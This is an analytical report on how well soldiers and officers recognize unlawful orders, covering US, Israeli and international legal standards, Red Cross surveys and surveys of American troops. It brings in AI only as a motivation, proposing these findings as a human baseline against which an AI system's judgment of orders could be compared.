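# How well human soldiers and officers recognize unlawful orders

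## What an unlawful order is and what recognizing one involves

An unlawful order is an order to do something the law forbids, even if the illegality is hard to see. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and can go to prison for disobeying them. They must also refuse plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and can go to prison for carrying them out. To meet both duties, a soldier has to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, often quickly and without a lawyer to ask.

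How well soldiers and officers recognize unlawful orders matters for AI as well as for armies. If an AI system is to judge orders, whether it would carry them out itself or warn the people who do, its performance can be compared with a human baseline, a measure of how well people judge them now. Measuring that baseline takes some care, because a soldier who obeys an unlawful order may have recognized that it was unlawful.

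### What a soldier risks by obeying and by refusing

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal law that governs American troops, makes it a crime to willfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection for lawyers who counsel troops, reprints the maximum penalties from the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials. The maximum is death in wartime and otherwise a dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay and five years' confinement.

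The rules also favor obedience. A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it bears the risk of being wrong. Conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobedience if the order turns out to be lawful. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful at a trial held long after the soldier had to choose whether to obey.

This inference of lawfulness does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime. Under Rule 916(d) of the manual, an accused who acted on orders has a defense unless he or she knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under the Defense Department's separate Law of War Manual, troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of armed conflict. This law, which the Red Cross calls international humanitarian law,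 is the set of international rules on how armies may fight and how they must treat people caught up in war. But troops need not screen orders for doubtful legal points, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, notes that the Uniform Code contains no crime of failing to disobey an unlawful order. The law enforces the duty to refuse only by limiting the defense of obedience to orders. Soldiers who carry out a manifestly unlawful order cannot use that defense when they are tried for the resulting crime, such as killing or torture. Soldiers who obey an order that was hard to recognize as unlawful usually can. So to stay out of prison, soldiers need to refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders and any others they recognize as unlawful. Testing an AI system on unlawful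 orders of every sort would hold it to a higher standard than the law sets for soldiers.

### How courts define a manifestly unlawful order

In the American wording, a manifestly unlawful order is one whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense and understanding. This standard refers to an imagined ordinary person, not the average recruit. Even if a survey found that four in ten soldiers missed an order's illegality, a court could still hold that they should have recognized it.

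The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has a similar defense with more conditions. Under Article 33, quoted in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, someone who committed a crime on orders escapes responsibility only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful by definition, but judges have to decide whether an order to commit a war crime was manifestly unlawful.

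Israeli courts use a more literary formula, which comes from the 1957–58 trial over the Kafr Qassem killings. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality must wave "like a black flag" over the order. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) recounts that the trial established the doctrine in Israeli military law. The columnist Yaron London quotes the rest of the passage in *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*. Halevy requires illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided the eye is not blind and the heart not corrupt. Illegality that only legal scholars can discern is not enough.

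An order to massacre civilians is unlawful under all of these tests, but the tests give different results in other cases. If a lieutenant with a law degree knows that an order breaks an obscure treaty rule, that knowledge alone rules out the defense of superior orders under the American rule and Article 33. Halevy's formula would not cover the order, because it applies only to illegality that is obvious on the order's face. Article 33 gives no defense to a militia volunteer who had no legal obligation to obey anyone, whereas Rule 916(d) does not require such an obligation. Halevy's formula also relies on revulsion, which the American and Rome texts leave out. London concedes that the heat of battle and the mood of comrades can dull this revulsion.

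Teaching material from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) emphasizes facts more than law. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order is guilty if they knew, or reasonably should have known, the circumstances that made it unlawful. According to the material, this rule is simple to state but much harder for a soldier to act on.

Judges have had few chances to make any of this more precise. The International Criminal Court first dealt with the defense of superior orders in its *Al Hassan* judgment, and the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* points out that the judges came to it on page 815 of 822. Maurer quotes the legal scholar Mark Osiel making a similar point about case law in general, that prosecutors tend to bring only the easiest cases, which involve obvious atrocities. Courts have therefore given little guidance on less obvious cases.

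### A clear order and a contested one

An order to shoot prisoners is about as clearly unlawful as an order can be. The Law of War Manual includes it among its examples, describing it as killing defenseless people who have submitted and are under effective physical control. The order fits Osiel's account of manifest illegality, as Maurer summarizes it, because no tactical circumstance could make the act lawful, so the soldier does not need to judge the situation. Lieutenant William Calley's plea that he had orders to kill the villagers of My Lai failed on this ground. Some lawful orders are just as easy to recognize. A commentary in War on the Rocks observes that an order to advance along one route and not another is lawful even if the subordinate thinks it a bad idea.

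Suppose a pilot is ordered to bomb a house where an enemy commander may be sleeping, with perhaps four civilians inside, or perhaps twelve. The relevant rule is proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. To apply it, the pilot would need to know how many civilians the planners expect to kill and how much military advantage they expect from killing the commander, but may know neither. The pilot would then have to decide whether the harm is excessive. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a 2023 revision that describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military target. That presumption helps a pilot decide who or what may be targeted, but not how much harm to bystanders is excessive.

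The manual makes some allowance for this by reducing the duty to refuse when the subordinate is not competent to evaluate whether an order breaks the rule. Bassok writes in *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* (2023) that Israel has moved this judgment, for airstrikes, from pilots to the military lawyers who advise commanders on operations. Bassok objects that this excludes the pilot's own perception.

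A single campaign can involve both orders whose illegality is hard to recognize and orders that are clearly illegal. In 2025 US forces carried out at least 35 strikes on boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. Maurer writes that most expert commentators concluded the strikes were illegal. Yet a drone operator who checked the order against the Manual for Courts-Martial would find nothing wrong with it, because it came down the chain of command, related to a military mission, and did not violate the operator's own rights. Judging whether the strikes broke treaties or murder statutes, or exceeded the president's powers, is a lawyer's job. The Law of War Manual, however, gives firing on shipwrecked survivors as another example of a clearly illegal order. Press reports in November 2025 described a second strike on survivors. Maurer did not know what orders had led to it, but held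 that nobody should ever obey an order to kill a shipwrecked crew.

### Recognizing, refusing and reporting

Recognizing an unlawful order means judging it to be unlawful when it is given. Refusal means not carrying it out, either openly or by evasion. Reporting means telling someone with authority about the order or the act, during the event or after it. *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020), a memo by the Defense Department's general counsel, lists refusing clearly illegal orders and reporting potential violations as separate duties of every service member.

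An example with invented numbers shows why it is useful to distinguish recognizing an unlawful order from refusing or reporting it. A hundred soldiers each receive the same unlawful order. Eighty recognize that it is unlawful, forty of those eighty refuse it, and twenty of those forty report it.

| Step (invented numbers) | Soldiers | Share of all 100 | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
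| Receive the unlawful order | 100 | 100% | – |
| Recognize it | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Refuse it | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Report it | 20 | 20% | 50% |

Of the sixty soldiers who obeyed, twenty did not recognize that the order was unlawful, and forty recognized it but obeyed anyway. An observer who saw only the conduct might conclude that all sixty had failed to recognize it. Someone working from the reports would underestimate recognition even more, because only twenty soldiers reported the order, though eighty had recognized it as unlawful.

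*Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes orders that guide from orders that coerce. With a guiding order, the soldier trusts the superior about the facts or the law and is therefore mistaken about one of them. With a coercive order, the soldier may know exactly what is wrong and obey under duress. The paper also emphasizes instinctive obedience, where the soldier complies more or less by reflex. These cases look the same from the outside, so a researcher studying recognition has to ask the soldier or find some trace of what the soldier thought at the time.

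A later step can also happen without an earlier one. A soldier may refuse an order out of fear or exhaustion, with no thought of the law. Another may obey the order and report it the next morning. The table simplifies this by showing only refusers reporting.

A soldier can miss an unlawful order by taking it to be lawful, or raise a false alarm by taking a lawful order to be unlawful. The example contains twenty misses, and it contains no false alarms only because everyone in it received an unlawful order. A study that used only unlawful orders could not detect false alarms, and a soldier who called every order unlawful would get a perfect score on it.

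False alarms matter a good deal if most orders are lawful. Suppose a force issues 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and its soldiers recognize 80 percent of the unlawful ones but wrongly object to 10 percent of the lawful ones. They catch 8 of the 10 and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one in thirteen of the 107 orders they object to is unlawful. Soldiers or machines with these error rates would make it hard for an army to function, which is a practical argument for presuming orders lawful.

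### The argument over where the line runs

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." President Trump accused the six of seditious conspiracy and treason. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly, saying the remarks had created confusion about the chain of command (The Washington Times, 2026). He also moved to cut Kelly's retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued in January 2026, and a federal judge blocked the punishment on February 12, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026).

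The government appealed. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that at the May 7 hearing, Judge Nina Pillard remarked that every cadet at Annapolis, the US Naval Academy, learns what Kelly had said. Judge Karen Henderson seemed more sympathetic to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The government's lawyers argued that Kelly had in effect told troops to disobey lawful orders, though Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* notes that they could not name a specific order he meant. They did not defend obedience to illegal orders, so both sides accepted the rule in the abstract and disagreed about what it covers.

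US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, and Maurer, a retired judge advocate (the American term for a military legal adviser), thinks Congress should adopt one. Under Maurer's draft, an order would be unlawful if it directs a crime or a breach of any federal or state law or treaty, conflicts with the recipient's rights, exceeds the authority of the person giving it, is contrary to the Constitution, or is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to a valid military purpose. Knowingly or recklessly giving such an order would become a crime, and the Uniform Code would include a duty to disobey one. Eugene Fidell, a military justice expert whom Maurer quotes, argued in 2020 that the law is probably as clear as it can be given how unpredictable military operations are, and that a soldier in serious doubt should ask a lawyer if there is time. Fidell seems right about the hard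 cases, because even with Maurer's definition, the drone operator over the Caribbean would still have to work out whether the strike breaks a treaty.

There is also disagreement about whether soldiers should obey orders that are lawful but wrong. Under Army doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, soldiers should disobey an "unlawful or immoral" order, but under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience is no excuse for disobeying a lawful one. One influential view among officers is that they should disobey, because they swear their oath to the Constitution and not to the president. Under a narrower version, officers could refuse an order only if it was illegal or manifestly unethical, and would have to report the refusal to superiors at once and risk punishment. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, proposes that when a lawful order seems to damage the constitutional structure, the officer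 should object in writing and copy an inspector general, but still carry out the order if the commander decides to go ahead. This disagreement affects measurement, because a soldier who has learned to reject immoral orders may object to a lawful one on purpose, and a researcher scoring by the Manual for Courts-Martial would record a false alarm.

Maurer also wrote that no study or survey had examined what leads a service member who is not a lawyer to conclude that an order is lawful or unlawful. Maurer guesses, from years of receiving orders, that soldiers are least likely to question an order when it comes from someone of much higher rank, when the task is routine, and when they trust the superior's judgment, which includes assuming that the superior has had a lawyer's advice.

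## Red Cross surveys of fighters and civilians

Maurer's complaint that nobody had studied how troops judge orders is fair, but the ICRC has asked tens of thousands of people what fighters may and may not do in war. Its questions described acts, not orders, so the answers cannot show what share of soldiers would recognize an unlawful order. They do give a rough idea of how many people hold the standards that recognition depends on, and how much support for those standards weakens when a case becomes specific.

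### The people who answered

In 1999, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions (the treaties that protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded in war), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hired the polling firm Greenberg Research to run a worldwide survey. *The People on War Report* lists 12,860 interviews in 12 countries that had lived through war, including Afghanistan, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Cambodia and Somalia. The researchers also held 105 focus groups and 324 in-depth interviews, and polled the public in France, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. A later ICRC study says the same survey covered some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. The lower count excludes interviews from a parallel research program, which may explain part of the difference.

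About 17 percent of the people interviewed in the war-torn countries said they had been combatants, which would be roughly 2,200 people. The share was much higher in some places. 
Among the Israelis, 54 percent had served in their country's armed forces, and 49 percent of the Palestinians said they had been combatants. But the overall percentages mostly reflect civilians' views.

The 2016 survey is less useful on this point. The polling network WIN/Gallup International questioned 17,762 people in 16 countries: ten affected by armed conflict, plus Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The ICRC's *People on War* (2016) describes the respondents as members of the general public and gives no separate results for people who had fought. The survey's figures are therefore evidence about the societies soldiers come from, and only indirectly about soldiers.

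### Attacks that kill civilians

In 1999 the interviewers first asked an open question about whether there was anything fighters should not do. In the war-torn countries 76 percent named something, 20 percent did not know, and 4 percent said everything was allowed. The interviewers then asked how combatants should behave when they attack to weaken the enemy. Sixty-four percent said they should attack only enemy combatants and leave civilians alone, 29 percent said they should avoid civilians "as much as possible", and 3 percent said they could attack both.

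Combatants chose "as much as possible" somewhat more often than other people did (34 percent to 28 percent). Greenberg Research considered this answer worrying because it blurs the line between fighters and civilians. A military lawyer might disagree. The law forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but under the proportionality rule, an attack on a military target can be lawful even if some civilians die, so "as much as possible" is arguably closer to the law than "leave civilians alone". Some of the combatants who chose it may have known the rules better than the civilians who didn't choose it.

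The Independent's *Survey*, a newspaper article on a later ICRC poll of 1,000 Britons, reports that seven in ten of those who had served in the military agreed that targeting civilians was legitimate. The newspaper may have counted people who only said that fighters should avoid civilians as much as possible, so the figure is not good evidence of support for massacres.

The ICRC also asked whether attacking enemy fighters in a populated village or town, knowing that many civilians would die, is wrong or just "part of war". The table compares the share who called it wrong with the share who said a captured fighter may not be tortured for information.

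| Answer | Group | 1999 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in a populated area is wrong | Everyone surveyed | 68% | 59% |
| Attack in a populated area is wrong | Countries affected by war | 71% | 78% |
| Captured fighter may not be tortured | Everyone surveyed | 66% | 48% |
| Captured fighter may not be tortured | Countries affected by war | 62% | 50% |

The overall fall in disapproval of attacks on populated areas comes largely from a change in who answered. People in war-affected countries made up about 82 percent of respondents to this question in 1999, but fewer than half in 2016. Disapproval rose within war-affected countries. The list of countries also changed, and some of the new results look doubtful. In Yemen, the share who called such attacks wrong rounds to 100 percent, as it does for torture and for attacks on hospitals. Populations are seldom unanimous, and some people may have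 given the answer that seemed safest.

### Torture

The fall in opposition to torture is harder to dismiss, because it appears in both rows of the table. Opposition fell by 18 points, but support rose by only 8, from 28 percent to 36, while the share who did not know or would not answer rose by 10. Among Americans, the share who would allow torture for information rose from 32 percent to 46. But the wording of the question changed between the surveys. In 1999 the interviewers asked whether it was true that a captured combatant "cannot be subjected to torture", which hints that a rule exists. In 2016 they asked whether a captured combatant can be tortured to obtain important military information.

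The 2016 interviewers then told everyone who would allow torture that a UN convention bans it and asked whether this changed their opinion. Thirty-seven percent of them said it did, and that they had not realized their country had agreed to the ban, while 59 percent still thought torture acceptable sometimes or always. Of everyone surveyed, about 13 percent changed their minds on learning of the ban, and about 21 percent accepted torture even after hearing that it was illegal.

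This is the closest either survey comes to distinguishing a failure to recognize that an act is unlawful from a knowing violation. The distinction is only approximate, since some of the 21 percent may also have been hearing of the ban for the first time.

### Calling an act wrong and knowing it is unlawful

The ICRC mostly asked whether an act is wrong, not whether it is unlawful, and the two judgments can differ. In the war-torn countries surveyed in 1999, 67 percent of respondents called it wrong to attack a populated area knowing that many civilians would die, but only 47 percent were aware of laws against such attacks. About one in four could say accurately what the Geneva Conventions are.

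The question about populated areas also has no correct legal answer, because whether such an attack is lawful depends on the military advantage the attacker expects, and the interviewers did not mention any. The law bans torture, however, whatever the advantage.

The answers also do not predict conduct. The foreword to Frésard's *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), a literature review for the ICRC, quotes the Swiss data specialist Reto Hadorn, who held that what people say in an interview has practically no statistical relationship to what they do in a real situation. The surveys are better evidence of failure to recognize unlawful acts than of success. Someone who sees nothing unlawful about torture in an interview is unlikely to recognize it as unlawful under fire, but someone who answers correctly may still miss the problem, or obey anyway.

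### From general rules to specific dilemmas

The ICRC wanted to know why fighters break rules that nearly everyone accepts. In *The roots of behaviour in war* (2004), Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard set out to test three hypotheses: that combatants hold humanitarian values just as civilians do, that violations involve moral disengagement (ways of justifying an act or shifting responsibility for it), and that group conformity and obedience to orders are the main causes of that shift in responsibility.

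ICRC researchers reanalyzed the 1999 survey with the University of Geneva, reviewed earlier research and questioned ICRC delegates. They also gave a questionnaire to about a hundred combatants and ex-combatants in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. It covered what the fighters knew of the law, what they thought of it, whether they intended to follow it, what they had experienced in the war and how they justified violations.

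The fighters agreed on general norms, such as that civilians must not be attacked. Agreement weakened when the researchers posed dilemmas, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard call this a gap between acknowledging a norm and applying it. By "applying" they mean what people say they intend to do, so the gap is between two sets of interview answers. The gap between those answers and real conduct could be wider.

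Their summary report gives no percentages for the four countries, but the 1999 survey shows how such a gap arises. Only 3 percent of people in the war-torn countries said that combatants could attack civilians and fighters alike. But 12 percent would accept attacks on civilians whom the enemy had forced to provide food and shelter, 22 percent on civilians who had provided them voluntarily, and 36 percent on civilians who had voluntarily carried ammunition. The ammunition case is legally harder, because civilians can lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Civilians don't lose it by giving a fighter a meal, so the 22 percent were mistaken about the law or did not care about it.

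The 2016 answers on torture follow the same pattern. In Nigeria, 61 percent called torture wrong, but 70 percent said that a captured fighter could be tortured to get important military information, so at least 31 percent gave both answers.

### How moral disengagement works

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard adapt their account from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Adults normally hold moral standards and avoid breaking them because they would condemn themselves if they did. But the standards restrain a person only when something activates them, and there are several ways to prevent that.

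A militiaman about to shell a village that has fed the enemy may first tell himself that his people are the real victims and will be victims again unless they strike first. He may then reason that the enemy did the same, that a people fighting for survival cannot keep to rules, and that this is in any case a "mopping-up operation". Next he can play down the effects, which is easier if he fires from a distance and never sees where the shells land. Finally, he can tell himself that the villagers are vermin or that they brought it on themselves.

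Obedience also lets a fighter shift his sense of responsibility to his commander, and conformity dilutes it among the members of his unit. Once he has shelled one village, refusing to shell the next would mean admitting that the first attack was wrong, so each act makes the next easier.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard observe that people can know an act is illegal and still consider it legitimate. A fighter who argues that the enemy did it first usually knows there is a rule, so he has recognized the violation and excused it. Drawing on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard also describe combatants who let a legitimate authority decide what their actions mean. If the commander says the villagers are fighters, such a combatant may never see a violation at all. A questionnaire about justifications, filled in months or years later, cannot easily show whether a fighter excused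 a violation he recognized or never recognized it.

### Violations without an explicit order

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard report that fighters sometimes violate the law because they are ordered to, but seem to do so more often because nobody has specifically ordered them to respect it, or because they have implicit permission to break it. For example, a commander might say nothing about how to treat prisoners, or make it clear that nobody will ask what happened to the prisoners.

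The study gives no count to support this claim and hedges it with "seem". Fighters' own excuses would suggest otherwise, since the study also notes that people tend to deny conforming to the group and cite obedience instead. If the claim is right, a test built on explicit unlawful orders covers only the smaller part of the problem. More often, the soldier has to notice that an order is missing or work out what a superior is hinting at, with no explicit wording to compare with the law.

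### Teaching the rules as law or as morality

*The Roots of Behaviour in War* concluded that the ICRC should present the law of armed conflict as a legal and political matter, not a moral one. It argued that fighters who morally disengage can stretch moral values until they permit almost anything, whereas no excuse makes an illegal act legal, and a legal norm draws a clearer line. It also argued that combatants should not be treated as morally autonomous, so armies should build the rules into training and orders and punish even minor violations. Spreading knowledge of the law would not be enough by itself, and could backfire among fighters already justifying abuses.

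Dale Stephens, an Australian legal scholar and former navy lawyer, objected that this gives too little weight to moral reasoning and soldiers' sense of identity, which also shape their behavior. The objection is strongest where the law is unclear, as with proportionality.

The ICRC's data give some support to appeals to both law and values. When people in the war-torn countries were asked in 1999 why certain acts were wrong, and could give up to two reasons, 49 percent cited human rights, 37 percent religion and 36 percent the law. An appeal to law alone would leave out the reasons many of them held. But in 2016, more than a third of those willing to allow torture said that learning of the legal ban had changed their minds. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a later ICRC study, revised the 2004 conclusion by giving values a larger role alongside the law.

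## Surveys of serving American troops and officers

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about refusing orders. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso reported the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025). Most of the troops knew that they must refuse some orders, but only a third to a half were willing to refuse specific orders to commit atrocities.

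### The general duty and particular orders

Nine percent of the troops said they would "obey any order", another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. The remaining 80 percent seem to be the "4 in 5" in the title.

The troops also described unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8 percent mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40 percent gave examples, most often harming civilians (26 percent). These groups and the 20 percent who would obey anything, did not know or had no comment add up to about 94 percent of the sample, so the lab may have sorted the answers to a single open question. If so, the 80 percent are the people who wrote something more than "obey any order" or "don't know", and a military lawyer might not accept everything they wrote. For example, one respondent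 would disobey an order to use the military for deportations, which a court might find lawful.

Support for the general principle is also high outside the forces. *Survey: Trust in the Military Depends on Lawful, Ethical, and Responsible Operations* (Lee and Voss, 2026) describes a poll that the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, ran with the research organization NORC. Half of the 2,800 respondents were veterans. Across the whole sample, 85 percent said it was important for the military to obey the laws of war, and 76 percent thought it appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order the leader knew was unlawful. The question assumed that the leader already knew the order was unlawful, so the 76 percent measures only support for refusal. More than 80 percent would hold military lawyers responsible for an illegal operation, along with civilian and military leaders.

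Fewer troops say they would disobey when they are asked about a specific order. Between a third and a half of the troops in the Massachusetts survey were willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. According to *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), the news site OpenVoiceNews' summary of the lab's report, the lab asked which acts were so obviously unlawful that respondents would have no choice but to disobey. Forty-five percent chose shooting unarmed civilians, 43 percent starving a civilian population, 38 percent detaining people in inhumane conditions, 37 percent torturing prisoners and 35 percent firebombing a city.

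The 45 percent figure for shooting unarmed civilians is better read as a minimum for how many troops recognize that order as unlawful. It is hard to believe that the other 55 percent do not think such an order is obviously unlawful. The question combines three judgments: that the act is unlawful, that this is obvious, and that the respondent would have to disobey. A soldier who did not mark torture may have thought it lawful, unlawful but not obviously so, or obviously unlawful but not worth a court-martial to refuse. If the troops were choosing from a list, some may also have marked one or two acts and skipped the rest.

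Someone can know that a duty to disobey exists and still fail to see that it applies to the order at hand, so the 80 percent does not measure recognition of any particular order. Neither figure measures conduct, so the 45 percent is not a refusal rate. Carpenter, quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, says whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

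Some refusals would also be hard to spot. Some of the troops said they would confront their superiors, but others said they would ask questions, create diversions, go absent without leave or fall "violently ill".

### How the questions changed the answers

Of the troops who were first asked whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would, compared with 56 percent of those who had already answered questions about the duty to disobey. If the lab split its sample evenly between the two versions of the survey, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so the 13-point effect is probably real.

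The earlier questions may have reminded the troops of a standard they already held, which would fit Bandura's idea that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them. The troops may also have inferred from the questions which answer the researchers hoped for. Either way, 69 percent is probably the better guide to how these troops would respond to a real order, since they wouldn't be asked about the duty to disobey before receiving one.

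Reminding troops of the law had a smaller effect. When the lab told them that shooting civilians violates international law, their willingness to disobey rose by 8 points, which is barely statistically significant if the groups were equally large. If most of the troops who would obey had not known the law, the reminder should have changed more minds. The ICRC's 2016 survey found a similar result for torture. Most of the people willing to allow it did not change their minds after hearing that it is illegal. In both cases, ignorance of the law seems to explain only part of the willingness to break it.

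A separate survey by the same lab, run with the polling firm YouGov on June 9–23, found less willingness to obey the nuclear order. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that, of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel, 44 percent would comply, 42 percent would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". Some in the last group wrote that it would depend on circumstances, such as whether an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon against the United States. The "other" option explains some of the difference between the surveys. Including veterans may explain some of it too, because they no longer face a court-martial for refusing. The two samples may overlap, since the remark about falling violently ill appears in accounts of both. The share who would obey the same order therefore ranges from 44 to 69 percent, depending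 on who answers, what they have just been thinking about and which answers they can choose.

Who gives the reminder may also matter. Oberfield's *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports an experiment on how US servicemembers would respond to a president's anti-democratic orders. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect. The second result matters because armies mostly rely on their own officers to teach the duty to disobey such orders.

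Carpenter and Santoso call their results preliminary. In their article, they do not explain how the lab recruited the 818 troops or how many people declined, and they give few of the questions in full. When UMass Amherst (2025) publicized the survey again in November, it mentioned newspaper columns about the findings but not a longer paper. The timing may also have affected the answers. The survey ran while troops were on the streets of Los Angeles, and some respondents named President Trump in their answers.

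### Soldiers and Marines in Iraq

The best-known figures on American troops come from a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, which Army medical researchers conducted between August and October 2006. The Army had sent Mental Health Advisory Teams to study its troops since 2003, and this fourth assessment, MHAT IV, was the first to include questions on battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later used the results to argue that armed robots might behave better than soldiers.

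Officials chose the units that had seen the most combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*), so the sample did not represent the whole force. Of the soldiers, 57 percent were junior enlisted, and about half were between 20 and 24.

*Where Are We?* (Ellis, 2013) reprints many of the soldiers' answers. Ellis, an Army major, also put similar questions to classmates at the Army's staff college, which educates mid-career officers. The table compares the share of each group that agreed with each statement.

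| Statement | Soldiers in Iraq, 2006 | Staff-college officers, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 97% |
| Noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 0% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a soldier's or Marine's life | 41% | 14% |
| Torture is acceptable to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 8% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 64% |
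| I met ethical situations in which I did not know how to respond | 28% | 27% |

Marines gave somewhat harsher answers than soldiers. Thirty-eight percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 44 percent would allow torture to save a comrade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

The officers appear far more law-abiding, but the comparison is skewed in their favor. Only 73 of the 289 officers Ellis contacted replied, and they had just completed the college's ethics course. They answered in a classroom rather than during a tour. Even so, 38 percent were neutral on torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half rejected it.

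The torture questions are also a poor test of whether soldiers recognize unlawful orders. The Army researchers asked whether torture "should be allowed", and a soldier can think it should be while knowing it is prohibited. The item on noncombatants is a closer test. About one soldier in six agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and a soldier who believes this could easily mistake an unlawful order to fire on civilians for a lawful one.

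Only the last row of the table covers real situations the respondents had faced. About a quarter of each group had been in ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, even though the groups' views on torture and civilians were so different. Lack of instruction does not easily explain this, as 86 percent of the soldiers said their training had made clear how they should behave toward noncombatants. The 28 percent leaves out the worst failures of recognition, because a soldier who carried out an unlawful order without a second thought would not have reported a problem. It also includes dilemmas that may have had nothing to do with orders.

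In 2007 the fifth team surveyed 2,279 soldiers in Iraq and 889 in Afghanistan, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment*. In 2009 the Center for the Army Profession and Ethic, an Army research center, ran a separate survey in Iraq that drew partly on the 2006 ethics questions. Ellis reports that 6 percent of those soldiers had "often or very often" faced ethical situations they did not know how to handle, and contrasts this with about a quarter in the other two surveys. But 59 percent had never faced one, which means 41 percent had at some point. The apparent improvement may come entirely from the change in answer options.

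### Admitting misconduct and reporting it

About 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed in 2006 admitted mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily, and 28 percent of the soldiers admitted insulting or cursing at noncombatants to their faces. Anonymity probably made these admissions easier, but some people will have kept quiet about acts that could send them to prison. At the staff college, a reviewer made Ellis ask officers what they had seen others do instead of what they had done themselves. Fourteen percent had seen military personnel physically abuse a noncombatant needlessly, and 20 percent knew of someone who had stopped a comrade from mistreating one.

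Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat noncombatants (*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*, 2007). The survey cannot show which of these came first, because it measured troops only once and they had often been through all three. It also does not show whether angry or exhausted soldiers failed to recognize that they were breaking the rules or had stopped caring about them.

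The surveys cover reporting in more detail than any other step. The table shows how many respondents favored reporting a member of their own unit for each offense.

| Offense by a member of the unit | Soldiers, 2006: "I would report" | Soldiers, 2009: "I would report" | Officers, 2013: "should be reported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 70% | 94% |
| Stealing from a noncombatant | 50% | 65% | 95% |
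| Mistreating a noncombatant | 46% | 63% | 93% |
| Violating the rules of engagement | 47% | 59% | 95% |
| Unnecessarily destroying private property | 43% | 58% | 90% |

Among the Marines in 2006, fewer than half would have reported a comrade even for killing or wounding an innocent civilian.

The 45 percent of soldiers who would not report the killing of an innocent person probably still recognized that it was wrong, since the wording of the question made the victim's innocence clear. More likely, loyalty to their comrades, fear of retaliation or doubt that anyone would act on the report held them back. The share who would report an offense also varied surprisingly little with its gravity. In 2006 only 12 points separated killing an innocent person from destroying property, which suggests that many soldiers applied a general attitude about informing on comrades to every offense.

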